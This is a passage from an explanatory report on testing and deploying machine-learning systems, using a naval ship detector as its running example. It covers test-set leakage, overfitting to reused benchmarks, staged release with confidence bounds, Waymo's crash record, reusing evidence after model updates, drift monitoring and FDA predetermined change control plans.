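The way people use a system in service can also hide its errors. If analysts look only at flagged images, their records will contain false alarms but no misses. They can correct this by checking a random sample of unflagged images, but this takes a lot of work. In the quiet waters described earlier, for example, 1,000 unflagged images would contain only three or four ships.

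The problem is harder when a system's action changes what happens next. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and nothing hits it, nobody can observe whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers can use data recorded before the intervention to simulate what would have happened without it, including how other drivers might have responded. Their confidence calculations do not allow for errors in this simulation.

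### Test images that resemble the training images

Developers who split drone video at random into training and test sets put nearly identical frames in both, which is the mistake the TÜV AUSTRIA auditors found. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) describes this problem in VisDrone, a widely used collection of drone images. A model can score well on such a test by memorising the background.

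Venkat and Anjali measured how much a detector's results can depend on how the data is split into training and test sets. In a public set of thermal images, the published split put frames from each of the 39 recording blocks in both sets. Their own small detector found 32.7% of people on that split but only 12.3% when they held out whole blocks. They caution that the gap isn't a clean measure of leakage, partly because they had tuned one component on some of the held-out frames. They also found that 66 of the 103 test images in a modified release of a mountain-search collection were exact copies of training images.

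*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026) found a similar effect in software that identifies drones from their radio signals. The software's score for telling two drone models apart fell from 0.74 to 0.46, about chance, when the test used only recordings absent from the training data.

Testers can prevent this by removing duplicates and keeping each flight entirely in one set. To make a claim about new waters, they must also hold out whole areas. This requires records of where each image came from. Venkat and Anjali had to infer the recording blocks from frame numbers, so they could not confirm that the blocks were separate flights.

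### Choosing the best of many versions

Even a test set kept separate from the training data gives inflated results if developers use it to choose a model. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the detector, all with a true miss rate of 5%, and tests each on 2,000 ship images. If chance affects each version independently, the lowest measured miss rate will be about 4.1%. If all 20 versions are inadequate, a test that passes an inadequate version 5% of the time will pass at least one of them about 64% of the time.

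Developers of language models can gain from the same effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Chatbot Arena let some companies test several models privately and publish only the best result. In the paper's simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points.

If the team settles on its 20 versions in advance, testers can correct for this with few extra images. They divide the permitted 5% risk among the versions, so that each has at most a 0.25% chance of passing wrongly. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, a version must then get through 117 images without a miss, rather than 59. Alternatively, testers can test only the chosen version on new images.

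### Learning from a hidden test

The correction fails if developers use each result to design the next version. They can learn about a test set this way without seeing it. For example, a developer could submit many sets of random answers, keep those that happened to score well, and combine them by majority vote. The combination would score above chance on the hidden images but be useless on new ones.

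*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) analyses how large a test set must be to withstand repeated use. If evaluators must report an accurate score for every submission, the size needed can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 would then require ten times as many images. Under an existing method called the Ladder, evaluators publish a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. The size needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the same increase requires only about twice as many images.

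The Ladder protects less well when evaluators report several criteria, because many more submissions can be the best at something. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks using only restricted feedback. When they were told only about new records in the overall score, their final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on new ones in an average of 49% of trials. When they also saw results by task for any entry that no earlier one had beaten on every task, this rose to 95%. A navy should report separate results for night, fog and small boats, but doing so gives developers more opportunities to fit their systems to the test.

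These were deliberate attacks, some using more than 32,000 submissions, and ordinary development seems to do less harm. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and chose their settings using the test data. This raised average accuracy by between 0.1 and 2.8 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. Each search tried only 30 random settings and did not learn from earlier results, so a more adaptive search could do more harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews other reassuring evidence, including studies in which improvements on old test sets mostly carried over to new ones. It also cites work showing that reuse can do less harm when a model chooses among many possible answers, but a detector with only two answers largely lacks this protection.

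The reassurance applies mainly to rankings. Scores that are two points too high may still show which detector is best, but they could make one that misses 6% of ships appear to meet a 5% limit.

The strictest remedy is a sealed test set that testers use once, after the developers have finished changing the model. Baygin and colleagues recommend a new sealed set whenever a result has influenced development. If new images are too expensive, testers can limit what they reveal. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes telling developers only whether a new version has replaced the old one. Later versions can then depend on the test set only through these replacement decisions. Testers count every possible sequence of decisions and divide the permitted risk of error among those sequences.

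Sun and colleagues tried this with an AI system that proposed changes to a classifier over 200 rounds. Their method accepted only real improvements, whereas up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other methods were not real improvements. Final performance with their method was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The guarantee still requires a test set that was not used in development and represents real use.

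The evidence needed for each new version also grows. Suppose testers have 10,000 images, compare one new version with the current one in each round, and find that the two give different results on 5% of images. The smallest improvement they can reliably detect is about 0.7 percentage points at first, but about 1.7 points by round 50, after five accepted changes. A team that makes small improvements will therefore eventually need new images.

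## Widening use in steps as evidence accumulates

Even a sealed test set contains only images the navy already has. To learn how the detector performs next winter, someone has to use it then, before evidence from that winter exists. Developers and buyers usually deal with this through staged release, starting on a small scale and widening use as evidence of safe operation accumulates.

The navy could begin in quiet waters, with analysts who still look at every image and use the flags only to decide which to look at first. A miss then delays detection only a little, and the analyst who finds the ship can record the miss. After thousands of images, the navy might let analysts skip most unflagged images in those waters, as long as they check a random sample. It would extend use to the busy strait and the smuggling coast later. At each stage, the navy would limit use to what its current confidence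 justifies, and good results would raise that confidence and permit wider use.

Bishop and colleagues call this loop confidence bootstrapping and warn that intuition is a poor guide to how fast it should run. A developer whose test car has driven 1,000 kilometres without an accident can't easily tell whether that justifies another 100 kilometres or another 1,000. Their model calculates how much further driving the car's record justifies.

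### The chance of a mishap in the next stretch of use

The model estimates how likely a system is to have any mishap during a stated amount of future use. A regulator deciding about next year can use this estimate without knowing the system's lifetime failure rate.

The simplest version suits systems that might have no dangerous faults. That rules out the detector, which has already missed ships. Suppose, though, that the drone carrying the camera has simple software that turns it back before it leaves its permitted airspace. A demand is one flight, and a mishap is a flight on which a fault in this software lets the drone out. An assessor is 90% sure, based on the design and the checks on it, that no such fault exists. The drone then makes 100 flights without a mishap, and she wants to know how likely it is to make another 100 without one.

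If the software has a fault, it fails on an unknown fraction q of flights. Let x be (1 − q)<sup>100</sup>, the chance that faulty software gets through 100 flights. By the earlier formula for fault-free software, the chance of 100 clean flights is 0.9 + 0.1x, and the chance of 200 is 0.9 + 0.1x². Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of another 100 clean flights after the first 100:

(0.9 + 0.1x²) ÷ (0.9 + 0.1x).

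The assessor doesn't know q, so she looks for the value that makes this chance lowest. If q is close to 1, x is close to 0. Faulty software would have failed already, so the clean record shows that this software is almost certainly fault-free. If q is close to 0, x is close to 1, and even faulty software would probably survive the next 100 flights. The chance is therefore high at both ends and lowest somewhere in between. Setting the derivative to zero gives

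x² + 18x − 9 = 0, so x = √90 − 9 ≈ 0.487.

At that value, the chance of another 100 clean flights is 97.4%. For another 1,000 flights, x² becomes x<sup>11</sup>, because the drone would have flown 1,100 flights in total, 11 times the original 100. The chance is then lowest at x ≈ 0.781, where it is 92.7%.

| Further flights after 100 clean ones | Worst-case failure rate if there is a fault | Chance of no mishap |
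|---|---|---|
| 100 | one flight in 139 | 97.4% |
| 300 | one flight in 209 | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | one flight in 405 | 92.7% |
| 10,000 | one flight in about 2,100 | 90.5% |

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that no other way of spreading the remaining 10% over possible failure rates gives a lower figure. The result depends only on the ratio of future to past use, so 100,000 flights without failure support the same percentages for the next 100,000.

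They also show how a prior that looks pessimistic can lead to an estimate that is too optimistic. Suppose the assessor treats every failure rate of faulty software as equally likely, so that such software would fail on half its flights on average. A hundred clean flights would then almost prove that there is no fault. The estimated chance of a mishap in the next 100 flights would be about 0.05%, compared with 2.6% in the worst case.

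The confidence horizon is the amount of future use over which the chance of a mishap stays below an accepted level. If the navy accepts 5%, its horizon after 100 clean flights is about 300 flights. If those are also clean, the total is 400 and the horizon becomes 1,200. The 5% risks from successive steps don't add up indefinitely. If the assessor's initial belief is sound, the chance that the software ever causes a mishap is at most 10%, since only faulty software can cause one.

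Much of this confidence comes from the initial belief. To predict a 95% chance of no mishap over a period 100 times as long as the past record, the assessor has to start out about 95% sure that there is no fault. Before the first flight, the worst case is software that fails every time, so even with 90% confidence that there is no fault, the chance of a mishap could be as high as 10%, above a 5% limit. The navy would need another safeguard for the first flights, such as an empty stretch of sea.

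### Why growth shortens the horizon

Ten drones use up a horizon of 300 flights in a tenth of the time one drone takes. If the horizon is three times past use and the fleet stays the same size, a clean year supports three more years. If the navy instead adds drones at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. It reaches four times its present level when the elapsed time doubles, so a clean year supports only one more year.

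If the horizon is k times past use, a fleet growing at any constant rate reaches it in √(k + 1) − 1 times the period that has already passed. In their main example, Bishop and colleagues set k at 5, which requires a prior confidence of 92% and a 5% limit on risk. A clean year then supports five more years of use for a constant fleet and 1.45 more years for a growing one.

Faster growth can stop the horizon from lengthening. If total use doubles every year, it quadruples in two years. With k at 3, the horizon is therefore always two years away, however long the clean record becomes.

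The people in charge can therefore control the risk by controlling how fast the fleet grows. Bishop and colleagues imagine a self-driving vehicle for a restricted site, such as a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which would support another 120 months of operation if the fleet stayed at five. If the company instead adds ten vehicles a month, that horizon shrinks to about 10 months. If it adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The extra months give managers and regulators more time to notice a problem and act on it.

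### Where the calculation stops applying

The calculation is valid only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes, so evaluators must account for software updates separately. As with any test, past use must also resemble future use, and a single test car can't sample every region where a company plans to operate.

Nobody can plausibly claim that software for driving on public roads has no dangerous faults, but over a short period a very low accident rate has almost the same effect as a rate of zero. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80% sure that a car has at most one accident in 100 million kilometres, and who accepts a 10% chance of an accident during testing. At each stage, she can approve up to three times as much further driving as has already been done. One car can drive for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. After those 13 car-months, the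 nine cars can drive for another 4.3 months. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, treating the very low rate as zero is reasonable for roughly the first 100 car-months, because even at one accident per 100 million kilometres, the chance of an accident in that time would be about 1%.

Over longer distances, even an acceptable system will have mishaps. Cars that cause an average of one death per 100 million miles have about a 10% chance of causing one in their first 10 million miles and a 50% chance within 70 million. But in this model, a single mishap reduces confidence in the system to zero, because it proves that the software has a fault, and the worst case is then a very high failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is right for a product that people had believed practically immune to such failures. Engineers would normally withdraw it, correct the fault and begin a new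 argument for what is in effect a new product.

That response makes little sense for a taxi service that has driven hundreds of millions of miles, because statisticians can estimate its accident rate directly from its accidents. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the period in between, when a fleet has had a few accidents but too few for a reliable estimate.

### Limiting the harm at each stage

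A run-time monitor, like the overseer described earlier, checks a system while it operates and switches it to a simpler, safer behaviour when something goes wrong. For example, a monitor in a mine truck might use lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect a fixed obstacle and brake if the truck approaches too fast. Such a function can be simple enough to justify high confidence that it has no faults. That confidence is harder to achieve on public roads.

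The detector's natural fallback is the analyst. Software could measure visibility and send her every image when the fog is thicker than in any test. This works only if there are still enough analysts to look at every image, so the navy shouldn't cut their number as soon as the detector seems to perform well.

Incident reporting helps developers learn from errors and near misses before anyone is hurt. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of the National Academies' study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), says that aircraft and other platforms must record sensor data in a form usable for retraining and send it back to developers. Some developers of self-driving cars save data mainly when the software and the human driver disagree, which reduces the amount to store and label. Military units at the front may lack the bandwidth to send even this smaller amount.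 The study committee also found that the Air Force units that would take over a new model had no staff or equipment to monitor or retrain it.

A stopping rule defines in advance which results will halt or reverse the release. Suppose the navy's limit is a 5% miss rate, and it decides to stop if the detector misses seven or more of the first 60 ships in new waters. A detector that just meets the limit would trigger this rule by chance about 3% of the time. One that misses 20% of ships, as the earlier one did at night, would trigger it about 97% of the time. If the navy applies the rule to every new batch of 60, a detector that just meets the limit has about a 45% chance of triggering it at least once in 20 batches. The navy can reduce that chance by requiring more misses to trigger the rule in later batches, but it should set the number before it sees the results.

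Rollback means returning to an earlier version or a narrower use. The navy has to keep the old version available and know which images the new one handled, so that analysts can recheck them. After a repair, the detector should restart at a small scale. Bishop and colleagues warn that attempts to remove defects from machine-learning systems may make the failure rate fluctuate without lasting improvement.

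### "Field to learn"

The National Academies committee recommends that Air Force leaders adopt a "field to learn" approach. A certified team first tests a system thoroughly away from operations. The system then goes to users, whose feedback developers use to improve it, with appropriate testing for every update. The committee combines this with a "measured risk" approach of fielding systems as fast as operational needs require while avoiding the unnecessary risks of immature or insufficiently tested ones.

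Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used image recognition on drone video, worked in a similar way. Its staff had no formal performance requirements for the models. According to the National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), users accepted a model mainly when they and the Maven team agreed that it performed adequately compared with existing methods. This lets users judge a system by what they need, but without limits written down beforehand, a unit under pressure may accept a risk that it would have rejected earlier.

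The committee wants decision-makers to consider the risks of inaction, and one of its speakers argued that some systems may perform so well that leaders will have to field them without full trust. But until testers and users have more experience with AI, the committee recommends leaning towards a "more cautious—but not inherently lethargic—approach". It also tells the Air Force to decide who assesses each risk, who may accept it and who may pause fielding. These decisions matter most when a programme is going well, because few people will want to slow it down then.

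### Waymo's record

The self-driving car company Waymo is the best-documented case of staged release. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. At the crash rate Waymo uses for human drivers in Phoenix, people would have about 0.14 injury crashes over the 2020 mileage, so a year without one would have been almost no evidence that the cars were safe. Human drivers would have about 41 over the 2024 mileage, which is enough to show whether Waymo's cars crash much more or much less often than they do.

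By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Waymo (2026) put the total three months earlier at just over 220 million, so about a fifth of those miles were driven in a single quarter. The table gives crash counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human crash rates as exact.

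| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo did this analysis itself. For its own cars, it counted the crashes it must report to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it used police records and mileage from the same areas and left out freeways. It then gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city. It published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download.

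Waymo raised the human injury crash rate in its comparison because police never record an estimated 32% of these crashes. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo didn't correct the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those rates are probably too low. It also couldn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so these figures don't show how Waymo compares with a careful human driver.

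Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body funded by insurers, used a different method in *Rise of the machines*. Because companies must report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, the researchers read the descriptions of reported incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. On this basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers.

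In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but it counts injury crashes over a longer period and adjusts for where in the city its cars drive. The IIHS study independently supports a lower crash rate, though not Waymo's exact figures, and it still relies on mileage and incident descriptions that Waymo supplied.

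Both comparisons have a further limitation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its account of the IIHS study. Driverless cars often travel with no one inside to be hurt, which can lower the injury rate even if the cars are no better at avoiding crashes. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect about 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles. RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive about that far without a single death to show that it was no worse than human drivers, and Waymo has only now reached that distance. One death over that distance would be compatible with a death rate anywhere from far below the human rate to almost twice as high. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and the national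 rate includes freeways and country roads, so the 95% reduction can't substitute for a comparison of deaths.

### Moving onto freeways

Waymo's record is also weak evidence about freeways. The human benchmark covers only surface streets, and Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study period. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Moving from city streets onto freeways widens a company's operating envelope, so the company should start there on a small scale, however long its record in the city.

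A count of injury crashes may also reveal a problem too late. Suppose several driverless cars enter a closed construction zone on a freeway but hit nobody. The injury rate stays the same, although the cars can't be relied on to recognise a closure. If the stopping rule covers such behaviour, the company or a regulator can halt freeway trips before anyone is hurt, and the cars can go back to city streets.

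### Who bears the risk of learning

Releasing self-driving cars in stages on public roads puts at risk people who never agreed to take part. Pedestrians gain little from a company's early test miles but can die because of them. In 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian. Later, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues note that these crashes reduced public confidence and were enough to shut down both programmes.

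The main reply is that if the new system is safer than human drivers, delaying it also leads to deaths. Waymo estimates that its cars, which drive more than four million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, keeping them off the road for a year would lead to about 46 more such crashes if people drove the same miles instead. The number could be lower, because the miles a taxi drives empty between passengers may not replace any human driving.

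This reply assumes that the system is safer than human drivers, which is what the early stages are supposed to find out, so it is much stronger for Waymo now than it was in 2020. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and developers think there is an 80% chance that their new system has one and a 20% chance that it has 12. If they release it at once for 100 million miles, they can expect 80 fewer crashes on average than with human drivers, but there is a one-in-five chance of 800 more. If they first drive two million miles, they will see about two crashes or about 24, and in the second case they can stop after about 16 extra crashes. The average benefit is then about 237 fewer crashes, minus any benefit lost to the delay. The delay would cancel the advantage of the first stage only if it prevented about two-thirds of the remaining 98 million miles from ever being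 driven.

The harm caused by delay therefore justifies a short first stage rather than an immediate wide release. It also justifies widening use promptly once the results are good, because waiting longer also harms people. A public authority should decide how much risk to accept on behalf of pedestrians, since a company gains from expansion and has a reason to set a generous limit. The authority should also have the power to halt the release, as California did when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. It needs both crash counts and mileage. US companies have to report crashes, but no national rule requires them to report how far their driverless cars travel, and Waymo's competitors publish little or no mileage data.

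## What old evidence is worth after a change

The calculations for staged release assume that neither the system nor its use changes. Suppose the ship detector has a good record from a year in quiet waters. The engineers then retrain it, the navy moves it to the busy strait, and the weather gradually gets worse. Each change makes the record a weaker guide to how the detector will perform.

Retraining can adjust every parameter in the model, so the new version may miss ships that the old one found, even on the same kinds of images.

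Moving the detector to a new place or task changes the mix of conditions it operates in, and sometimes how often it fails in each condition, even though the model stays the same.

A slow shift in the inputs, known as drift, can do the same damage as a move, but nobody decides on it. Smugglers switch to smaller boats or salt clouds the lens, and nobody knows on which day the old record stopped applying. (An agent that stores memories can also change without a new version, as a later section explains.)

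IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, argue that this can be too strict. Small changes rarely make a system much less reliable, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much it should count.

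### Carrying a record over to a new version

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to two versions of a self-driving car, A and B. As in their earlier example, the assessor is 90% sure that A is 100 times safer than human drivers. After A drives 69 million miles without a death, she is 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then replaces A with B, and she wants the same confidence in B.

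The answer depends on how sure she is that B is no worse than A. The last column of the table applies the same method to the ship detector, where the old version needed 83 clean images to support a miss rate below 1%.

| Confidence that B is no worse | Confidence in B before it drives | Clean miles B needs | Clean images a new detector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | none | none |
| 99% | 94% | about 19 million | 24 |
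| 80% | 74% | about 170 million | 218 |

At 80%, B needs more than twice as many miles as A did, although A's record is good and B is probably at least as safe. The reason lies in the worst-case prior. Let T be the assessor's confidence that A meets its target failure rate e, c her confidence that B is no worse than A, and p the failure rate she wants to rule out. The worst prior divides her belief among three cases:

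- Both versions just meet the target, with probability T + c − 1.
- Both are just too dangerous for the claim, with probability 1 − T.
- A is almost perfect and B is just too dangerous, with probability 1 − c.

After n<sub>A</sub> clean miles by A and n<sub>B</sub> by B, these cases have weights of about

(T + c − 1)(1 − e)<sup>n<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>B</sub></sup>, (1 − T)(1 − p)<sup>n<sub>A</sub> + n<sub>B</sub></sup> and (1 − c)(1 − p)<sup>n<sub>B</sub></sup>.

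Her confidence in B is the first weight divided by the sum of all three. With c at 80%, the weights start at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. A's 69 million miles halve the second weight but leave the third unchanged, because an almost perfect A would have produced the same clean record. Her confidence in B therefore starts at 74%, compared with 90% for A.

An assessor could ignore A and assess B from scratch, and she would need only 69 million miles if she had independent grounds for being 90% sure that B met the target. But in this example her 90% belief is about A, and she has only the weaker claim that B is probably no worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the results with and without the old evidence, but warn that discarding knowledge may be unwise.

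A longer record for A reduces the miles B needs only up to a point. With c at 99%, B needs no miles of its own once A has driven about 93 million. If A's clean record passes about 14 billion miles, B needs some again, because the assessor is by then nearly certain that A is almost perfect, and in the worst case B is too dangerous when A is almost perfect. With c at 80%, B needs at least about 160 million miles of its own, however long A's record is.

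Another way to reuse old evidence is to use the assessor's beliefs about the old version's failure rate as her prior for the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that this can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the old detector misses 0.1% of ships and a 10% chance that it misses 50%. If she held the same beliefs about the new detector, 100 images without a miss would practically rule out the 50% miss rate. But if the old detector did miss half of all ships, the update may have reduced that to 1%, and a detector that misses 1% has a 37% chance of passing the same test. The assessor should then be only about 96% sure that the new detector misses just 0.1%.

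### Improvement however good the old version was

An excellent A with an inadequate B is an odd combination, and Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to it. But an assessor who says only that B is probably no worse than A has not ruled it out. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) rule it out with a stronger assumption called unconditional improvement. The assessor must have the same confidence c that B is no worse than A, no matter how safe A really is.

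Under this assumption, more clean experience with A no longer reduces confidence in B. As A's clean record grows, confidence in B approaches c, even before anyone has tested B. An assessor who is 99% sure of the improvement could in theory approve B for a 95% claim without new tests. An assessor who is only 90% sure would need some tests of B, however long A's record.

Developers can justify the assumption for some updates. If engineers lower the score at which the detector flags an image from 0.5 to 0.4 and change nothing else, it will still flag every image that it flagged before, so it cannot miss a ship that it used to find. They could get the same guarantee by running the old and new models together and flagging an image if either model does. Both changes can increase false alarms, so the guarantee covers only misses. It could still fail if the engineers introduce a software bug, which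 is why c stays below 100%.

Neither ordinary retraining nor a better development method justifies the assumption. A better method makes new detectors better on average, but it may produce a poor one to replace an unusually good one.

### Carrying a record into a new setting

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes a self-driving car that stays the same while its surroundings change. The car has driven in a city in autumn and winter, and the assessor wants to claim that in spring and summer it will fail in at most one driving situation in 1,000. Adverse conditions, such as rain or darkness in heavy traffic, make up 14% of situations in the colder months and 9% in the warmer ones. This makes her 90% sure that the car is no more likely to fail in the warmer months. She is also 80% sure, for each period, that it fails in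 at most one situation in 10,000.

With 200 clean trials in the new period and none from the old one, her confidence is 0.844. It rises to about 0.899 with 1,000 old trials and then levels off. Those 1,000 trials replace about 120 new ones.

These figures are probably too high for a worst case. The paper omits its proof, and the formula that Salako and colleagues published for the same assumptions gives about 0.85 after 1,000 old trials. Confidence also eventually falls under that formula instead of levelling off. Levelling off would make more sense under unconditional improvement, which the paper doesn't assume.

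The method also needs a plausible claim that the new setting is no worse. The navy couldn't make that claim if it moved the detector from the shipping lane to the smuggling coast, where the estimated miss rate was 13.8% instead of 2.3%. It could still reweight the miss rates for each condition, as described earlier.

### Evidence that an update is no worse

Salako and colleagues suggest that assessors decide how confident to be that an update is no worse by looking at the history of similar changes, such as how often past repairs made a system less reliable. By the earlier rule for development methods, three successful updates and no failures would justify 80% confidence in the next one, but 99% confidence would require 98 successes and no failures. The developers must also have tested those past updates well enough to know that they succeeded.

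Regression testing gives more direct evidence about a particular update. Testers run the new version on cases that the old one has already processed and look for results that have become worse. Suppose they run both versions of the detector on the same 2,000 ship images:

| | Ship images | Missed by old version | Missed by new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ships | 1,400 | 15 | 10 |
| Small boats by day | 400 | 5 | 20 |
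| Small boats at night | 200 | 40 | 10 |
| All | 2,000 | 60 | 40 |

The update reduces the miss rate from 3% to 2%, but the detector now misses four times as many small boats by day. Suppose the new version finds 45 of the 60 ships the old version missed, but misses 25 that the old version found. If the testers ran only the 60 old failures, they would see 45 repairs and none of the new misses, so they also need to keep old successes in the regression set. If the developers trained the new version on the old failures, testers also need new images of the same kind.

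Testers can limit how often new misses may occur in each condition, since rejecting every update that causes one would block nearly all retraining. For example, testers might run the new version on 598 independent images from one condition, all of which the old version got right. If the new version finds the ship in every image, they can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 0.5% of such images.

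Running an update side by side with the old version tests it on current images, whereas a regression set contains only past ones. Both versions process the same live images, but the analyst sees only the old version's flags. If the two disagree on 300 of 10,000 images, people need to label only those 300 to learn which version makes fewer errors, because on the other images both are right or both are wrong. Those labels won't show the total miss rate, since a ship that both versions miss causes no disagreement.

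Side-by-side running works less well when a system's actions affect what happens next, as with the braking monitor described earlier. Developers then need to use a simulation and test the complete system.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) studied a simulated car driven by a neural network, with a separate monitor that used lidar to detect hazards and brake. They saved the network at several stages of training, tested each stage on the same scenarios, and replayed the recorded trips to see which crashes the monitor would have prevented. They found that further training the network could make the monitor less effective, and that the car as a whole could even become less safe while the network became safer.

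More training can improve the network but make the whole system less safe if it removes the hazards that the monitor handles well and leaves those it handles badly. Suppose the network causes 100 hazards per million kilometres and the monitor prevents 95% of the resulting crashes, which leaves five. After more training, the network causes only 40 hazards, but the monitor prevents only 80% of the resulting crashes, which leaves eight. A regression test of the network alone would show a large improvement even though crashes had increased.

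Developers can reduce the amount of retesting by limiting what an update may alter. If they change only how the display draws a flag, and checks confirm that the model still receives the same images and produces the same scores, the old miss rate for the model still applies. They would need to test only the display and how analysts respond to it. (A later section discusses how users adjust to updates.)

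### Monitoring for drift

CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a Pentagon briefing, includes software for measuring drift in its list of tools for testers. To monitor the detector, the navy would need a reference set, which should be the images that support its current claim. For each image it could record the brightness, the visibility, the apparent size of any vessel and the detector's score. Every week it would compare the distribution of these measurements in new images with the distribution in the reference set. If it compared each week only with the one before, it might never notice visibility getting slightly worse every week for six months.

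A change in the images, such as a greyer sea, doesn't necessarily make the detector miss more boats. Conversely, the detector may start missing boats with new camouflage while brightness, visibility and scores look much as before. The navy therefore also needs labels that don't depend on the detector's flags.

Labels arrive late, so a rise in the miss rate can go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose patrols confirm 100 ships from each week's images, but their reports take four weeks. The navy expects the detector to miss three of those ships and raises an alarm if it misses eight or more. If the miss rate jumps from 3% to 10%, each week's labels have a 79% chance of triggering the alarm, but the first of them arrive four weeks after the jump. If 1,000 ships pass each week, the detector will have missed about 280 more than usual by then. If the rate rises only to 5%, each week's labels have just a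 13% chance of triggering the alarm. To find small changes sooner, the navy can add up the excess misses over several weeks.

Measurements of the images are available immediately, but the more of them the navy monitors, the more false alarms it gets. With 20 independent measurements, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm per week, the navy will get at least one false alarm in about 18% of weeks. It could respond to a single alarm by labelling extra images, and reserve a full retest for stronger evidence.

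It should write down in advance what triggers a retest:

- A condition appears that lies outside the tested envelope, such as sea ice.
- The labelled misses reach the alarm level.
- The mix of conditions changes enough to push the estimated miss rate above the limit.
- Someone changes the camera, the radio link or another part of the system.

A change in the mix of ships can give warning of a higher miss rate before any labelled misses arrive. In the shipping lane, small boats at night were 2% of ships, and the estimated miss rate was 2.3%. If their share grew to about 11% and the share of large ships by day fell by the same amount, the estimate would reach 5%. The navy could set the trigger at a share of 8% to leave time for new tests.

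### Approving future changes in advance

Retraining is a common response to drift, but it produces a new version that may need approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers use a predetermined change control plan to seek approval for some future changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and release them, and assess their effects. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without another marketing submission for each one.

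FDA proposed predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for AI in 2019. A 2022 law gave it explicit legal authority for them, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers don't have to use a plan.

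The plans are meant for narrow changes, and FDA recommends that each include only a limited number of specific modifications (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). The manufacturer needs a new submission if a change falls outside the plan or fails the plan's criteria (law firm Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which regulators from several countries agreed on in August 2026, limits changes to those that keep the device within its original intended use. Under its principles, manufacturers should set numerical acceptance criteria in advance, retest any function a change might affect, even unintentionally, and have a way to block the release of a change that fails. The principles are not binding, and some countries may not accept predetermined change control plans.

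A similar plan for the ship detector might allow the engineers to retrain it every three months on new images from the same camera. Each version would have to have a miss rate below 5% on a sealed test set and stay within a stated margin in every condition. Adding a new camera or using the detector to select targets would need separate approval.

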